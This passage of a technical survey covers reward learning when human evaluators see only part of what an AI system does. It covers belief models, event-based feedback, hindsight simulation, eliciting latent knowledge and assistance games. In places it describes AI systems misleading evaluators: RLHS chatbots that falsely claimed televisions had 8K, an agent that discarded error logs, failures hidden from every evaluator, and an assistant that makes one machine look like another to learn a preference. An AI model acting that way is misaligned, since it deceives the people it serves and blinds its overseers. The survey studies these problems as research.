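where Q depends on B and on which return functions the learner allows, but not on the error. The same bound limits how far the learner can misjudge the worth of any policy. As ρ shrinks to zero, so does the damage.

How small ρ has to be depends on Q, which grows when B comes close to merging two return functions. In the NumPy example, the learner estimates the value of a quiet success by dividing by the probability the evaluator assigns to it. If the evaluator assigns 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91, the estimate is 4.95 when the correct value is 5. If the evaluator assigns 0.02 and the learner assumes 0.01, the estimate is 10, although the error in B is still one percentage point. When the evaluator considers a possibility unlikely, its value has little effect on the feedback, and dividing by the small probability makes the learner's estimate more sensitive to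 errors in B.

The bound is very loose. In the example with two noisy actions, Q is 981, so the bound allows an error of 0.001 in B to shift the returns by about 2.2. Solving the equations directly shows that the shift cannot exceed 0.007. The theorem is useful as a guarantee that a small error in B won't change the returns abruptly, but much less useful for deciding how accurately to measure people's beliefs.

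*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* has a parallel result about the learner's own beliefs. The learner is unsure of the state, and its mistakes about the state add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual error due to limited data.

The result depends heavily on the ambiguity being zero. In the CUDA example it is not zero, and even ρ = 0 gives no protection.

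### Features in place of whole trajectories

Nobody knows a real person's B, and it would be too large to write down. B needs a column for every trajectory, and a Robotaxi run of twenty moves, with three options at each move, allows about 3.5 billion sequences of actions. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs differ from person to person and that people in complex environments don't form beliefs about the entire state. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

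Lang and Forré build their theory on that suggestion. A *feature* is a high-level property of a trajectory, such as whether a piece of code has a security hole. The evaluator's *ontology* λ lists how strongly each feature is really present in each trajectory. Their *feature beliefs* ε list how strongly they believe each feature to be present when they see an observation. They also attach a weight to each feature, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. The true return is the sum of the real strengths times the weights, and the feedback is the sum of the believed strengths times the same weights:

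G(trajectory) = Σ λ × weight, feedback(observation) = Σ ε × weight

A *human belief model* consists of the features, the ontology, the feature beliefs and any restrictions on the weights that the designer knows in advance. The learner must find the weights. For simplicity, the main part of the theory assumes that evaluators can give numerical ratings. The theory also covers people who see everything but misunderstand some of it, since ε can differ from λ even when nothing is hidden.

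One of the paper's examples is about a child, Alice, who rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, in that order:

| Story | Feature strengths | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear storytelling and moral lessons. If n and m are their weights, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. It then follows from story 1 that rule-breaking has a weight of −2, and from story 3 that scariness has a weight of 1. These four ratings are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story whose features are known. If the designer knew beforehand that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always opposite, story 3 would be unnecessary.

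Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function. A model is complete whenever the real feature strengths of every trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator believes they saw in various observations. The model can therefore be complete even if the evaluator misjudges individual observations, as long as their beliefs vary enough across observations.

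In a second example, the evaluator rates blocks of code instead of stories, and the features are security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but has a security hole that the evaluator misses. If they notice no holes in the other blocks either, the weight for security holes is multiplied by zero in every rating. The learner could then give that weight any value, including a positive one, and reward insecure code.

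Adding a single block in which the evaluator spots a hole solves the problem. Suppose validity is worth 3 and a security hole −8. The evaluator gives 3 to the block whose hole they missed and −5 to the block whose hole they saw. The learner models the evaluator as believing that both blocks are valid but only the second has a hole, so it attributes the difference of −8 to the hole. It also has the information that the first block contains a hole, so it lowers that block's return from 3 to −5. The mistaken rating is still useful, because the learner can infer from it that validity is worth 3.

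### A model that can stand in for the true one

In these examples, the learner knows the evaluator's features, what each trajectory actually contains, and what the evaluator thinks it contains. This is still far more than anyone knows about a real person, so Lang and Forré ask whether a different model could serve the same purpose.

One belief model *covers* another if, for any weights in the other model, it has weights that give the same return to every trajectory and the same feedback on every observation. Its features needn't resemble the other model's. If a model covers the evaluator's true belief model and is also complete, the true return function is the only one in it that fits the feedback.

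There is a trade-off between covering and completeness. A designer who is unsure which features matter can add more of them, so that the model covers a wider range of possible evaluators. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, so a richer model needs more varied feedback to resolve the ambiguity. Reducing the model to a minimum doesn't solve the problem either. A model with the single feature "goodness" fits any evaluator perfectly, but to specify it the designer would have to know how good every trajectory is.

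Advance knowledge can relieve the tension, as Lang and Forré show with a simplified robot hand. The hand moves on a two-by-two grid that contains a button, and the evaluator wants the hand to press when it is on the button. The evaluator sees each press, but because they watch from below, they can tell only whether the hand is on the left or the right, not how high it is. They ignore orientation when thinking about the scene, so a position and its mirror image are the same to them.

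In the covering model, every position is separate, but mirrored and rotated positions must have equal rewards, and only pressing can earn a reward. These restrictions remove the ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't see half of the hand's movement. Without the symmetry requirement, the ambiguity returns. The learner could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one position and subtract 1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image, and the feedback would not change, because the two positions look the same from below and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely.

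### Borrowing the features of a foundation model

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The network produces a list of internal activations when it processes a text or a video. Researchers using sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking these activations down, have found that many concepts people recognise correspond to weighted sums of activations. If all of the evaluator's features also correspond to such sums, the activations can serve as the features of a covering model, and nobody needs to list the evaluator's features.

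The procedure uses two versions of the network. The first takes the full trajectory as input and serves as the ontology, while the second takes only the observation and should represent how the evaluator interprets it. The learner fits a *linear probe*, with one weight per activation, to predict the evaluator's feedback from the second version's activations. It then applies the same probe to the first version's activations to compute returns for full trajectories, and trains the policy on those returns.

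In the robot-hand case, the second version would infer a probable grasp from the flat video, as the people did. The probe would learn that the activations for "grasp" predict approval. The first version would use the hand's real position, detect no grasp and give the hovering no credit.

The hard part is making the second version fail where the evaluator fails. Lang and Forré offer three ideas:

- If the evaluator's only handicap is missing information, use the same network for both and show it just the observation. This is ordinary RLHF with one change: while the reward model learns from the feedback, it sees what the person saw and no more.
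- If the evaluator also misunderstands what they see, prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Use an earlier checkpoint from the network's training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as a person.

The first idea is by far the most practical and needs no theory of the evaluator's psychology, but it assumes that the network draws the same conclusions from the video as people do. The second has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges, in that a network can imitate a person's mistakes in its output while its activations still encode the truth. Researchers have used this to detect false statements by language models. Because the probe reads activations, an imitation confined to the output would be useless. There is some evidence that imitation can extend to the activations, since a network trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments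 developed activations that also predict human brain activity during the same tasks.

The first version of the network must encode more than the evaluator understands. For example, if the evaluator cares whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the network's activations must encode the answer even when the evaluator cannot work it out. Lang and Forré assume a network this capable because their proposal is meant for overseeing powerful future AI systems.

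Pairwise comparisons add a technical difficulty because they determine the values of observations only up to a constant. A probe can produce such a constant from the activations, and the weights that do so may shift the returns of different trajectories by different amounts. This cannot happen if the total activation is the same for every input, but in most networks the total varies.

No test of the full proposal seems to have appeared since. The closest work in subject is *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well six language models infer what users believe. It grades written answers, while the proposal depends on what a linear probe can read from activations. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated evaluators in small environments, where researchers can calculate the ambiguity and predict when the method should fail. They also suggest training a sparse autoencoder on the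 capable network and checking whether the features a person would overlook disappear in the version that stands in for the evaluator.

Covering therefore only partly answers the objection that nobody knows B. It removes the need to write down a person's beliefs, but the theorem still requires the stand-in to reproduce them exactly. Lang and Forré have not yet shown that small errors in the stand-in do little harm, as has been shown for small errors in B. They also assume that the evaluator's values are a weighted sum of features, and that the learned return function can take whole trajectories as input.

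Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs can't replace evidence that the evaluator never gives. For the learner to find out how bad something is, evaluators must at least sometimes believe they are seeing it, or the designer must know in advance how its value relates to that of something they do notice. If an agent learned to hide one kind of failure from everyone, every time, the learner would get no feedback about how bad that failure is.

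## Judging only events

A belief model has to represent what the evaluator thinks happened throughout a run. A third approach asks people to judge only *events*, which are discrete occurrences with a name, such as picking up a passenger or hitting a parked car. The learner works out what each event is worth to the evaluator and adds up the results:

G(trajectory) = Σ (number of times the event occurred) × (value of the event)

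In Robotaxi, this reduces the unknown objective to three numbers.

The main advantage of this approach is that it separates what happened from how good or bad it was, while a judgement of a whole run mixes the two. On the half-hidden map, an evaluator who sees a crash on the left can show that crashes are bad. If the simulator records every crash, the learner can also deduct 5 for each one on the right. It needs no model of what the evaluator believes about the hidden half, because someone who is wrong about how often the bus crashes can still be right about how bad a crash is.

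Judging only events also has practical advantages. Events are rare, so there should be less to judge. A crash has a definite time and description, so it is clearer what the evaluator is judging than when they rate how well the bus is driving at some arbitrary moment. People can also read and check the resulting objective, so if the learner's table of values lists a crash at +5, the designer can spot the mistake before the bus moves.

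All of this depends on having a list of events and a way to detect them.

### Reading event values from faces

Cui and colleagues introduced Robotaxi in an early test of whether people's reactions to events reveal what the events are worth. They filmed 17 people while each watched three episodes of a bus following fixed, deliberately imperfect routes. The bus's earnings determined the viewers' pay. The researchers told viewers they were recording reactions for research, but didn't ask anyone to teach the bus.

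The six authors first tried to interpret the recordings themselves. Each watched one episode per viewer, with coloured shapes hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object by how the viewer reacted. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match with the true ranking, −1 for the exact reverse, and averages 0 for random guesses. Their average score was 0.21, with individual authors ranging from −0.18 to 0.57. Only the best author's result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

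Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict, from a short stretch of facial and head movements, whether the viewer had just seen an event worth +6, −1 or −5. On episodes kept out of the training data, its rankings were significantly better than chance. Ten new viewers then watched a bus driven by a program that used their faces to update its probabilities for the three objects' values during the drive. In nine of the ten sessions, the program earned more than a random policy would. In seven, it finally gave the highest probability to values that lead to optimal driving.

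The network took no information about the game as input, so the researchers could also test it on another task. A robot arm earned +2 for putting a can in a recycling bin and −1 for putting in anything else. Fourteen of the original viewers each watched seven of eight fixed runs, and the network scored how positive their reactions were. When the runs were ranked by average score, the ranking had a τ of 0.70 with the true one (p = 0.034). This is a good result for a network trained on a bus game, but it rests on a single ranking of eight runs, with all the viewers pooled. The network's time window was also too short for the arm's movements, so the researchers averaged its scores over each whole run and no longer tied reactions to particular events.

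In the Robotaxi tests, the learner already had the list of events and the three possible values, and only had to match each event to its value. The viewers had nothing else to attend to, and the network did not account for their changing expectations, which can alter how someone reacts to the same event.

### Silence between events

Most of a run passes without any reaction, and the learner has to decide what this silence means. The simplest interpretation is that nothing important happened, but silence can also signal disapproval, since many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a learner that infers what a particular trainer's silence means.

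In their model, the trainer decides whether an action was right, and is mistaken with probability ε. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If it seems wrong, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punish it. Therefore

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who rewards most right actions and ignores most wrong ones might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is good evidence that the action was wrong. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, and the learner can infer nothing from it.

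The basic algorithm, SABL, stores the probability that each action is the right one in each situation. After the evaluator responds or stays silent, it multiplies each probability by how likely that reaction would be if the action were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The next time the situation arises, it picks the most probable action. The designer has to supply μ₊ and μ₋.

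An extended version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit rewards and punishments have identified the right action in some situations, the algorithm can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. It starts from a guess at the behaviour the trainer wants, weighs the possible values of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well they explain the record, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score

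α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where α is positive, and β is positive if the trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms on volunteers who trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats arriving from twelve points around the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in six they mainly punished. In the second of two studies, I-SABL learned the complete behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Some of these volunteers were recruited through dog-training communities, so the gain may be smaller with other people. Paid online workers who trained the same dog responded frequently to both right and wrong moves in 85% of sessions.

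Misinterpreting silence is worse than ignoring it. In a simulated grid world with a trainer who mainly gave rewards, I-SABL identified the right policy after 69 steps on average, while a learner that ignored silence took 153. A learner that treated silence as approval failed in most runs. Some people also change what their silence means during training, which the model cannot represent. One volunteer rewarded every correct response at first, then only some of them, while ignoring mistakes throughout.

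I-SABL also assumes that the trainer sees every action. If a Robotaxi trainer punishes most of the crashes they see and otherwise stays silent, I-SABL will infer that silence means approval. When the bus crashes on the hidden half of the map, I-SABL will then count the trainer's silence as evidence that crashing was right.

### Learning an event from examples

Some events are easier to show than to define. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that learns to recognise an event from examples of states in which it has happened. A person might supply pictures of a block in the right place without knowing how a robot could get it there.

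In this framework, the system maximises the probability of an event instead of a total reward. The designer chooses whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. The choice can change which policy is best. Suppose a run has two steps. Policy A makes the event happen with probability 0.9 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, while policy B gives it an independent probability of 0.5 each time. Policy B is better if the event should happen at both steps, with a probability of 0.25 against 0.09. Policy A is better if once is enough, with 0.91 against 0.75. For longer runs, Fu and colleagues work backwards from the end:

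P(at least once from now on) = p + (1 − p) × P(at least once later)

where p is the probability that the event happens now. They tried both goals on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. Training for "at least once" brought the block to within 0.25 of the target at its closest, compared with 0.36 for "at every step", although the average distances were almost the same.

The probabilities come from a classifier trained on the examples. VICE alternates between two steps. It runs the current policy and trains the classifier to distinguish the resulting states from the examples, and then it improves the policy using the new classifier. A state that the classifier mislabels in one round becomes a negative example in the next. It would be simpler to train the classifier once, to distinguish the examples from states that a random policy reaches, and use its output as the reward, but the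 policy might then find states that the classifier misclassifies.

In one test, a four-legged simulated robot had to crawl to a spot three metres away. When the event was required at every step, the robot ended up on average 0.64 from the goal with VICE and 2.71 with the fixed classifier. The true signal, a reward of 1 for being in the goal region, left it 1.61 away. Fu and colleagues attribute VICE's advantage over the true signal to shaping, meaning that the learned probabilities guide the robot before it reaches the goal. In a simple maze, where such guidance matters less, the true signal did better than VICE.

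VICE does not require people to demonstrate a task, but they may still have to supply many examples. The crawling robot needed 500, the maze 1,000, and a task of pushing an object 10,000. The examples also leave out whatever the evaluator cannot see. If they are flat images like those that misled people about the robot hand, the classifier will not learn to recognise a real grasp, however much it is retrained.

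### Reward machines

A sum of event values ignores order, which matters in many tasks. For example, a bus delivers a passenger only if it picks them up before stopping at their destination. A *reward machine* handles order with a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes in which each event moves the system from one node to another. For deliveries, the nodes could be "no passenger", "carrying" and "delivered", and the machine would give a reward on the move from "carrying" to "delivered". People can check such a diagram by tracing a few runs through it.

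*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns the diagram from a teacher's answers. The teacher compares two sequences of events and says which is better, or that they are equally good. REMAP also occasionally proposes a complete machine. The teacher either accepts it or gives a sequence for which the machine is wrong, along with the correct value.

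REMAP keeps a table with the beginnings of sequences as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell stands for the value of the sequence formed by its row and column. The learner doesn't know these values at first, so it fills the cells with symbols and records which values are equal and which are larger. Two beginnings share a node if their values match for every continuation in the table.

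In the delivery task, the events are P (pick up) and D (stop at the destination). The teacher considers P alone, D alone and the empty sequence equally good, so REMAP proposes a machine with a single node. The teacher rejects it and gives the sequence PD, with a value of 1. Adding D improves P but not the empty sequence, so REMAP adds D as a column, which splits the two into different nodes. PD has a higher value than either and becomes the third node. The learner now represents carrying a passenger as a separate stage, even though carrying is worth nothing by itself.

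Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine with a number of questions that grows only polynomially. If the learner can test its proposals only on sampled sequences, the machine it finds is guaranteed only to be probably approximately correct. Both guarantees require the teacher and learner to know all the events and possible output values in advance, and the teacher to answer consistently, unlike the error-prone evaluator of the sigmoid model. Even consistent preferences give only an order, so the teacher must also supply exact values when rejecting a proposal.

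Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the need for a list by inferring both the events and the machine from a skilled agent's behaviour. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For example, a bus that drives towards the destination after one history and away from it after another is probably carrying a passenger only in the first case. The method collects all such pairs of histories, then uses a logic solver to find an assignment of states to events, and a set of moves between nodes, that make the two histories in each pair end at different nodes.

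Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are enough for this, where |S| is the number of states and u is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. If the states are only the 64 squares of the Robotaxi grid and the machine has at most three nodes, that is 576 steps. Their active version extends the histories gradually, and they demonstrate the results on small grid worlds. The method replaces human feedback with the policy of an agent that already pursues the objective, so it can't help an evaluator who can judge a task but not perform it.

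### Event labels for robots

Robotics researchers have recently used events to avoid labelling every frame of a video. A common shortcut is to label each frame of a successful demonstration with the share of the time that has passed, so that the halfway point counts as 50% complete. This goes wrong when a robot drops a cup, because the clock keeps running while the task goes backwards. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, keep the time labels for smooth successes and use four kinds of event for other runs:

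- *Progress stall*: the task stops advancing for a while.
- *Regression and recovery*: the robot loses something it had achieved, then restores it.
- *No further progress*: the task never advances beyond a certain point.
- *Unrecovered regression*: the robot loses something it had achieved and does not restore it.

Annotators mark the event and a state to compare it with, but they don't have to estimate how much of the task is complete. For a cup that the robot drops and picks up again, the model incurs a penalty on the frames in between:

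penalty = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the progress the model predicts for the frame, p_before and p_after are its predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a margin. Suppose p_before is 0.6, p_after is 0.65 and m is 0.1. If the model predicts 0.7 while the cup lies on the table, the penalty is 0.04, and it disappears once that prediction falls to 0.5. During training, the robot gains reward when predicted progress rises and loses reward when it falls, in addition to its reward for finishing the task.

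Nie and colleagues compared event labels with judgements of whole runs in a controlled test on four simulated tasks. They started from time labels and added either events or preferences between runs, using the same extra recordings. Success averaged over the course of training was 36.7% with events, 19.4% with preferences and 19.6% with time labels alone. Further training on events without time labels worked less well than the combination, although it produced a model that ordered states correctly slightly more often. Correct order doesn't determine how far apart the model's predictions are, and they varied by only about 0.002 within a run, which left the robot almost no reward to learn from.

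There is less evidence on labour. When Nie and colleagues adapted their model to a new task on a real robot, someone spent about one minute marking events in five flawed runs. But building the general model took much more work. People inspected all of the roughly 100,000 recordings and annotated the 72,592 they kept, independently of a first pass by GPT-5.6 Sol. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the human and model annotations agreed on the main kind of event 88% of the time. Reviewers examined 1,370 doubtful cases and sided with the human annotator in 1,079 of them. Nie and colleagues didn't measure how long frame-by-frame labelling would have taken, so it is unclear how much time marking only events saved.

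Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, reduce the work by using sensors to detect possible events, which people then verify. For example, a closing gripper suggests a grasp, and an electrical contact shows when a wiping tool touches a table. They report no time saved either. Their robot uses events to predict its own movements up to the next event, not to learn what a person values. Adding event prediction alone raised success at handing over a microphone from 76% to 92%, but cut success at opening a microwave from 54% to 16%. Lou and colleagues suggest that coarse guidance is not enough for tasks that depend on precise contact.

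Rating a robot's progress also does not seem especially laborious. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked one group of 20 people to estimate how complete a robot's task was, from 0 to 100, and another group to give general ratings on the same scale. The first group took an average of 22 minutes and 3 seconds, and the second took 23 minutes and 10 seconds. Neither this difference nor the difference in reported workload was significant. In a second study with flawed runs, estimates of completion varied less between people than general ratings did. Nobody in these studies judged events, so a direct comparison of the effort is still missing.

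### What the list leaves out

An invented example shows what an incomplete list can cost. Suppose the Robotaxi evaluator dislikes hard braking and values each instance at −1, but hard braking is not on the list of events. The bus can choose between two routes:

| | Passengers | Roadblocks hit | Hard brakes | Event score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Route 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

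The learner picks route 1 and loses 3. Its values for the listed events are all correct, so more judgements of those events won't help. If late braking lets the bus reach passengers sooner, further training will encourage it, because braking late doesn't lower the event score.

Comparing whole routes would provide the missing information, but a learner with the same list would misinterpret it. With β = 0.5, the evaluator prefers route 2 with a probability of 0.82, which converts to a difference of 3. According to the list, the only difference between the routes is that the bus hits a roadblock on route 2. With no other data, the learner would conclude that hitting a roadblock is worth +3. In Lang and Forré's terms, the list does not cover the evaluator's true belief model, since no values for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars can reproduce the true returns.

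A designer who doesn't know the task can't know which events matter to it. They could provide a very long list, but each extra event needs a detector and, like an extra feature in a belief model, more feedback. The evaluator knows the task, but may not think of braking until it happens. The four kinds of event in Event2Reward partly avoid this problem, because stalls and regressions can occur in almost any task, but the annotators still need the task instruction to decide whether the robot has lost progress. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't make a transition explicit if nobody labelled it, and that with too many labels, events stop being a useful summary of the behaviour.

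When a skilled agent is available, the list can be learned from its behaviour, as Shehab and colleagues do. Another option is to start with a short list and extend it when its predictions fail. In the braking example, the event score predicts that the evaluator will choose route 1 in about 62% of comparisons, but they choose it in 18%. Over twenty comparisons, that is roughly four choices instead of twelve, which is enough to suggest that something is missing from the list. The evaluator could then explain what was wrong with route 1, or sensors could be used to identify sharp drops in speed as a candidate event, much as they are used to identify candidate grasps in LM-X. If an event is hard to define, the evaluator could supply examples to train VICE to recognise it.

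This check relies on the evaluator noticing the hard braking when they compare the routes. If they overlook it, their choices will match the event score and nobody will have a reason to extend the list.

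## Showing the evaluator more and letting the system ask

OpenAI improved the evaluators' view of the robot hand by adding white lines to the scene, without having to model the evaluators' beliefs. The fourth approach generalises this fix. Labels can't reveal a fault that evaluators never notice, so the designer collects better labels, either by giving the evaluator a better view or by letting the system and the evaluator exchange information.

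### Paying for some full inspections

Evaluators can often see more of the behaviour with extra effort. Someone could replay both halves of the Robotaxi map, or a security expert could read a program line by line, but this is rarely practical for every run. The designer then has to divide the available effort between a few careful judgements and many quick ones.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on questions with two possible answers. In their fictitious currency, a correct label cost $1 and an unreliable one, produced by a small language model, cost $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and tried different ways of dividing each budget. The best results, averaged over three sets of questions, were:

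| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best mix for $257 is about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money roughly in half. Cheap labels teach the model the task up to a point, after which extra money is better spent on correct ones. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad exam-style benchmark, 256 correct labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's ability but did not reliably do so for the 8B model.

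After training the model on the cheap labels, Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the questions it was least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets.

The cheap labels came from a small model, and people with a partial view may make more systematic mistakes than that model. Suppose everyone who sees only the left half of the Robotaxi map approves of runs that crash on the right. The learner will then be confident that those runs are good, and a method that inspects only uncertain cases will skip them. Inspecting some runs at random would reduce this risk.

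### Rating after the consequences

An evaluator can read every word of a chatbot's advice and still not know whether it was good, because that depends on what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with simulated shops. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the chatbot, which has the specifications of three televisions. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told the customer that two of them had 8K, a clear case of deceptive inflation.

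Their remedy, *hindsight simulation*, delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. After the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K. Exaggeration no longer earns a better rating, because the television's features don't depend on how the chatbot described them.

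Liang and colleagues also calculate how much hindsight is enough. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the difference in return that they judge is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0 and about 0.05 when N = 50.

The researchers scored the chatbots by customer utility, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They trained Llama-2 7B with a larger language model playing the customers. With immediate feedback, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated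 the outcomes.

They then tested chatbots based on Llama-3 8B with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
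| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A designer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

This is strong evidence for the method where the outcome is simple and the customer soon discovers it. The method will help less if the simulation is wrong or the harm takes longer to appear, as with a security hole that nobody exploits for years. Hindsight can also miss lost opportunities. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

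### Questioning the system

Sometimes the system has better information than any person about what happened. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond without changing what the camera shows. If the system's internal activity represents the theft, people would like to train a *reporter*, an added component that reads this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

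During training, people can mark the reporter's answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the system represents will get full marks, but so will one that works out what a person watching the camera would believe. The two differ only when the camera misleads people, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases, so asking more questions of the same kind can't separate them.

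Later work has been largely experimental. Mallen and Belrose place their study in this line of research, along with work on detecting tampered measurements and on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model trained on unreliable labels becomes more accurate than the labels. They argue that such training often brings out knowledge the model already has, because a few dozen or a few hundred examples can improve its answers to unrelated questions. These experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know. There does not yet seem to be any guarantee that a reporter stays truthful when nobody can check it, so questioning the system is the least developed way of showing the evaluator more.

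### Assistance games

So far the evaluator has only labelled what the system did. An *assistance game* makes the evaluator a player, usually called the human, who acts alongside an AI assistant. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human teaches and the assistant asks questions when this raises their shared reward, though the rules require neither.

In a *partially observable assistance game*, each player also sees only part of the state. At every step, both players choose an action, the state changes, and each receives an observation that may depend on what the other did. A player's policy can depend on everything they have seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher average return. RLHF is the case where the human's only action is to choose between two trajectories.

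*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) begins with a hopeful example. An assistant has to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if not, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, whereas the RLHF agent in the earlier CUDA example learned to discard them.

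An assistant that shares the human's goals still does not always show them everything. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a complete log is more informative than a copy with lines blacked out, because someone could make the copy from the log but not the log from the copy. They find three reasons for interfering: to tell the human something, to learn what the human wants, and to prevent a mistake.

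### A list with versions missing

Suppose there are ten CUDA versions, and the human asks for a list of the available ones. Only some of the ten are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can see which versions are compatible but can't send a message. It can only remove versions from the list, which it can do in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, including removing none. The human then picks a version, and the reward is 1 if that version is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

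Suppose four versions are available, at least one is compatible, and the 15 combinations that fit this are equally likely. Any particular version is compatible in 8 of them, so a human who picks from the full list succeeds with probability 8/15, or about 53%. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the human always succeeds by picking any version still on the list. They don't need to decode anything or know that the assistant has edited the list.

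This seems to contradict a standard theorem of decision theory that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. The theorem holds because the decision-maker can always ignore the information and act as before. Here, the assistant's choice of which versions to remove depended on something only it could see, so a human with the full list doesn't know which versions to ignore and can't act as before.

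The conflict disappears if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. A human who knows the policy can learn from the short list which versions are both available and compatible, and from the full list which are available. Neither list can be derived from the other, so the short list isn't just a censored version of the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere, judged by its whole policy. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the assistant could switch to it, and the human could ignore the extra detail and act as before. The result extends the classical theorem to two players with a common goal.

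The incentive to remove versions also disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it sees. Assistants can write messages, but the proof for the second condition assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the human understands them. Real people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

### Hiding to ask, and hiding to prevent mistakes

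In another example, the human picks one of two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of processor. The assistant knows neither preference, but must later choose between a GPU and a CPU machine on the human's behalf. The right choice now is worth 1, and the right choice later is worth 10.

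Suppose both machines now on offer are CPU machines of different brands. If the assistant shows them truthfully, the human picks their favourite brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs and has to guess later, for an average of 5, which makes 6 in total. The assistant could instead make one machine look like a GPU machine. The human's choice then reveals the preference that matters. They get their favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is certain to be right, for a total of 10.5. (These totals assume that either preference is equally likely to go either way.)

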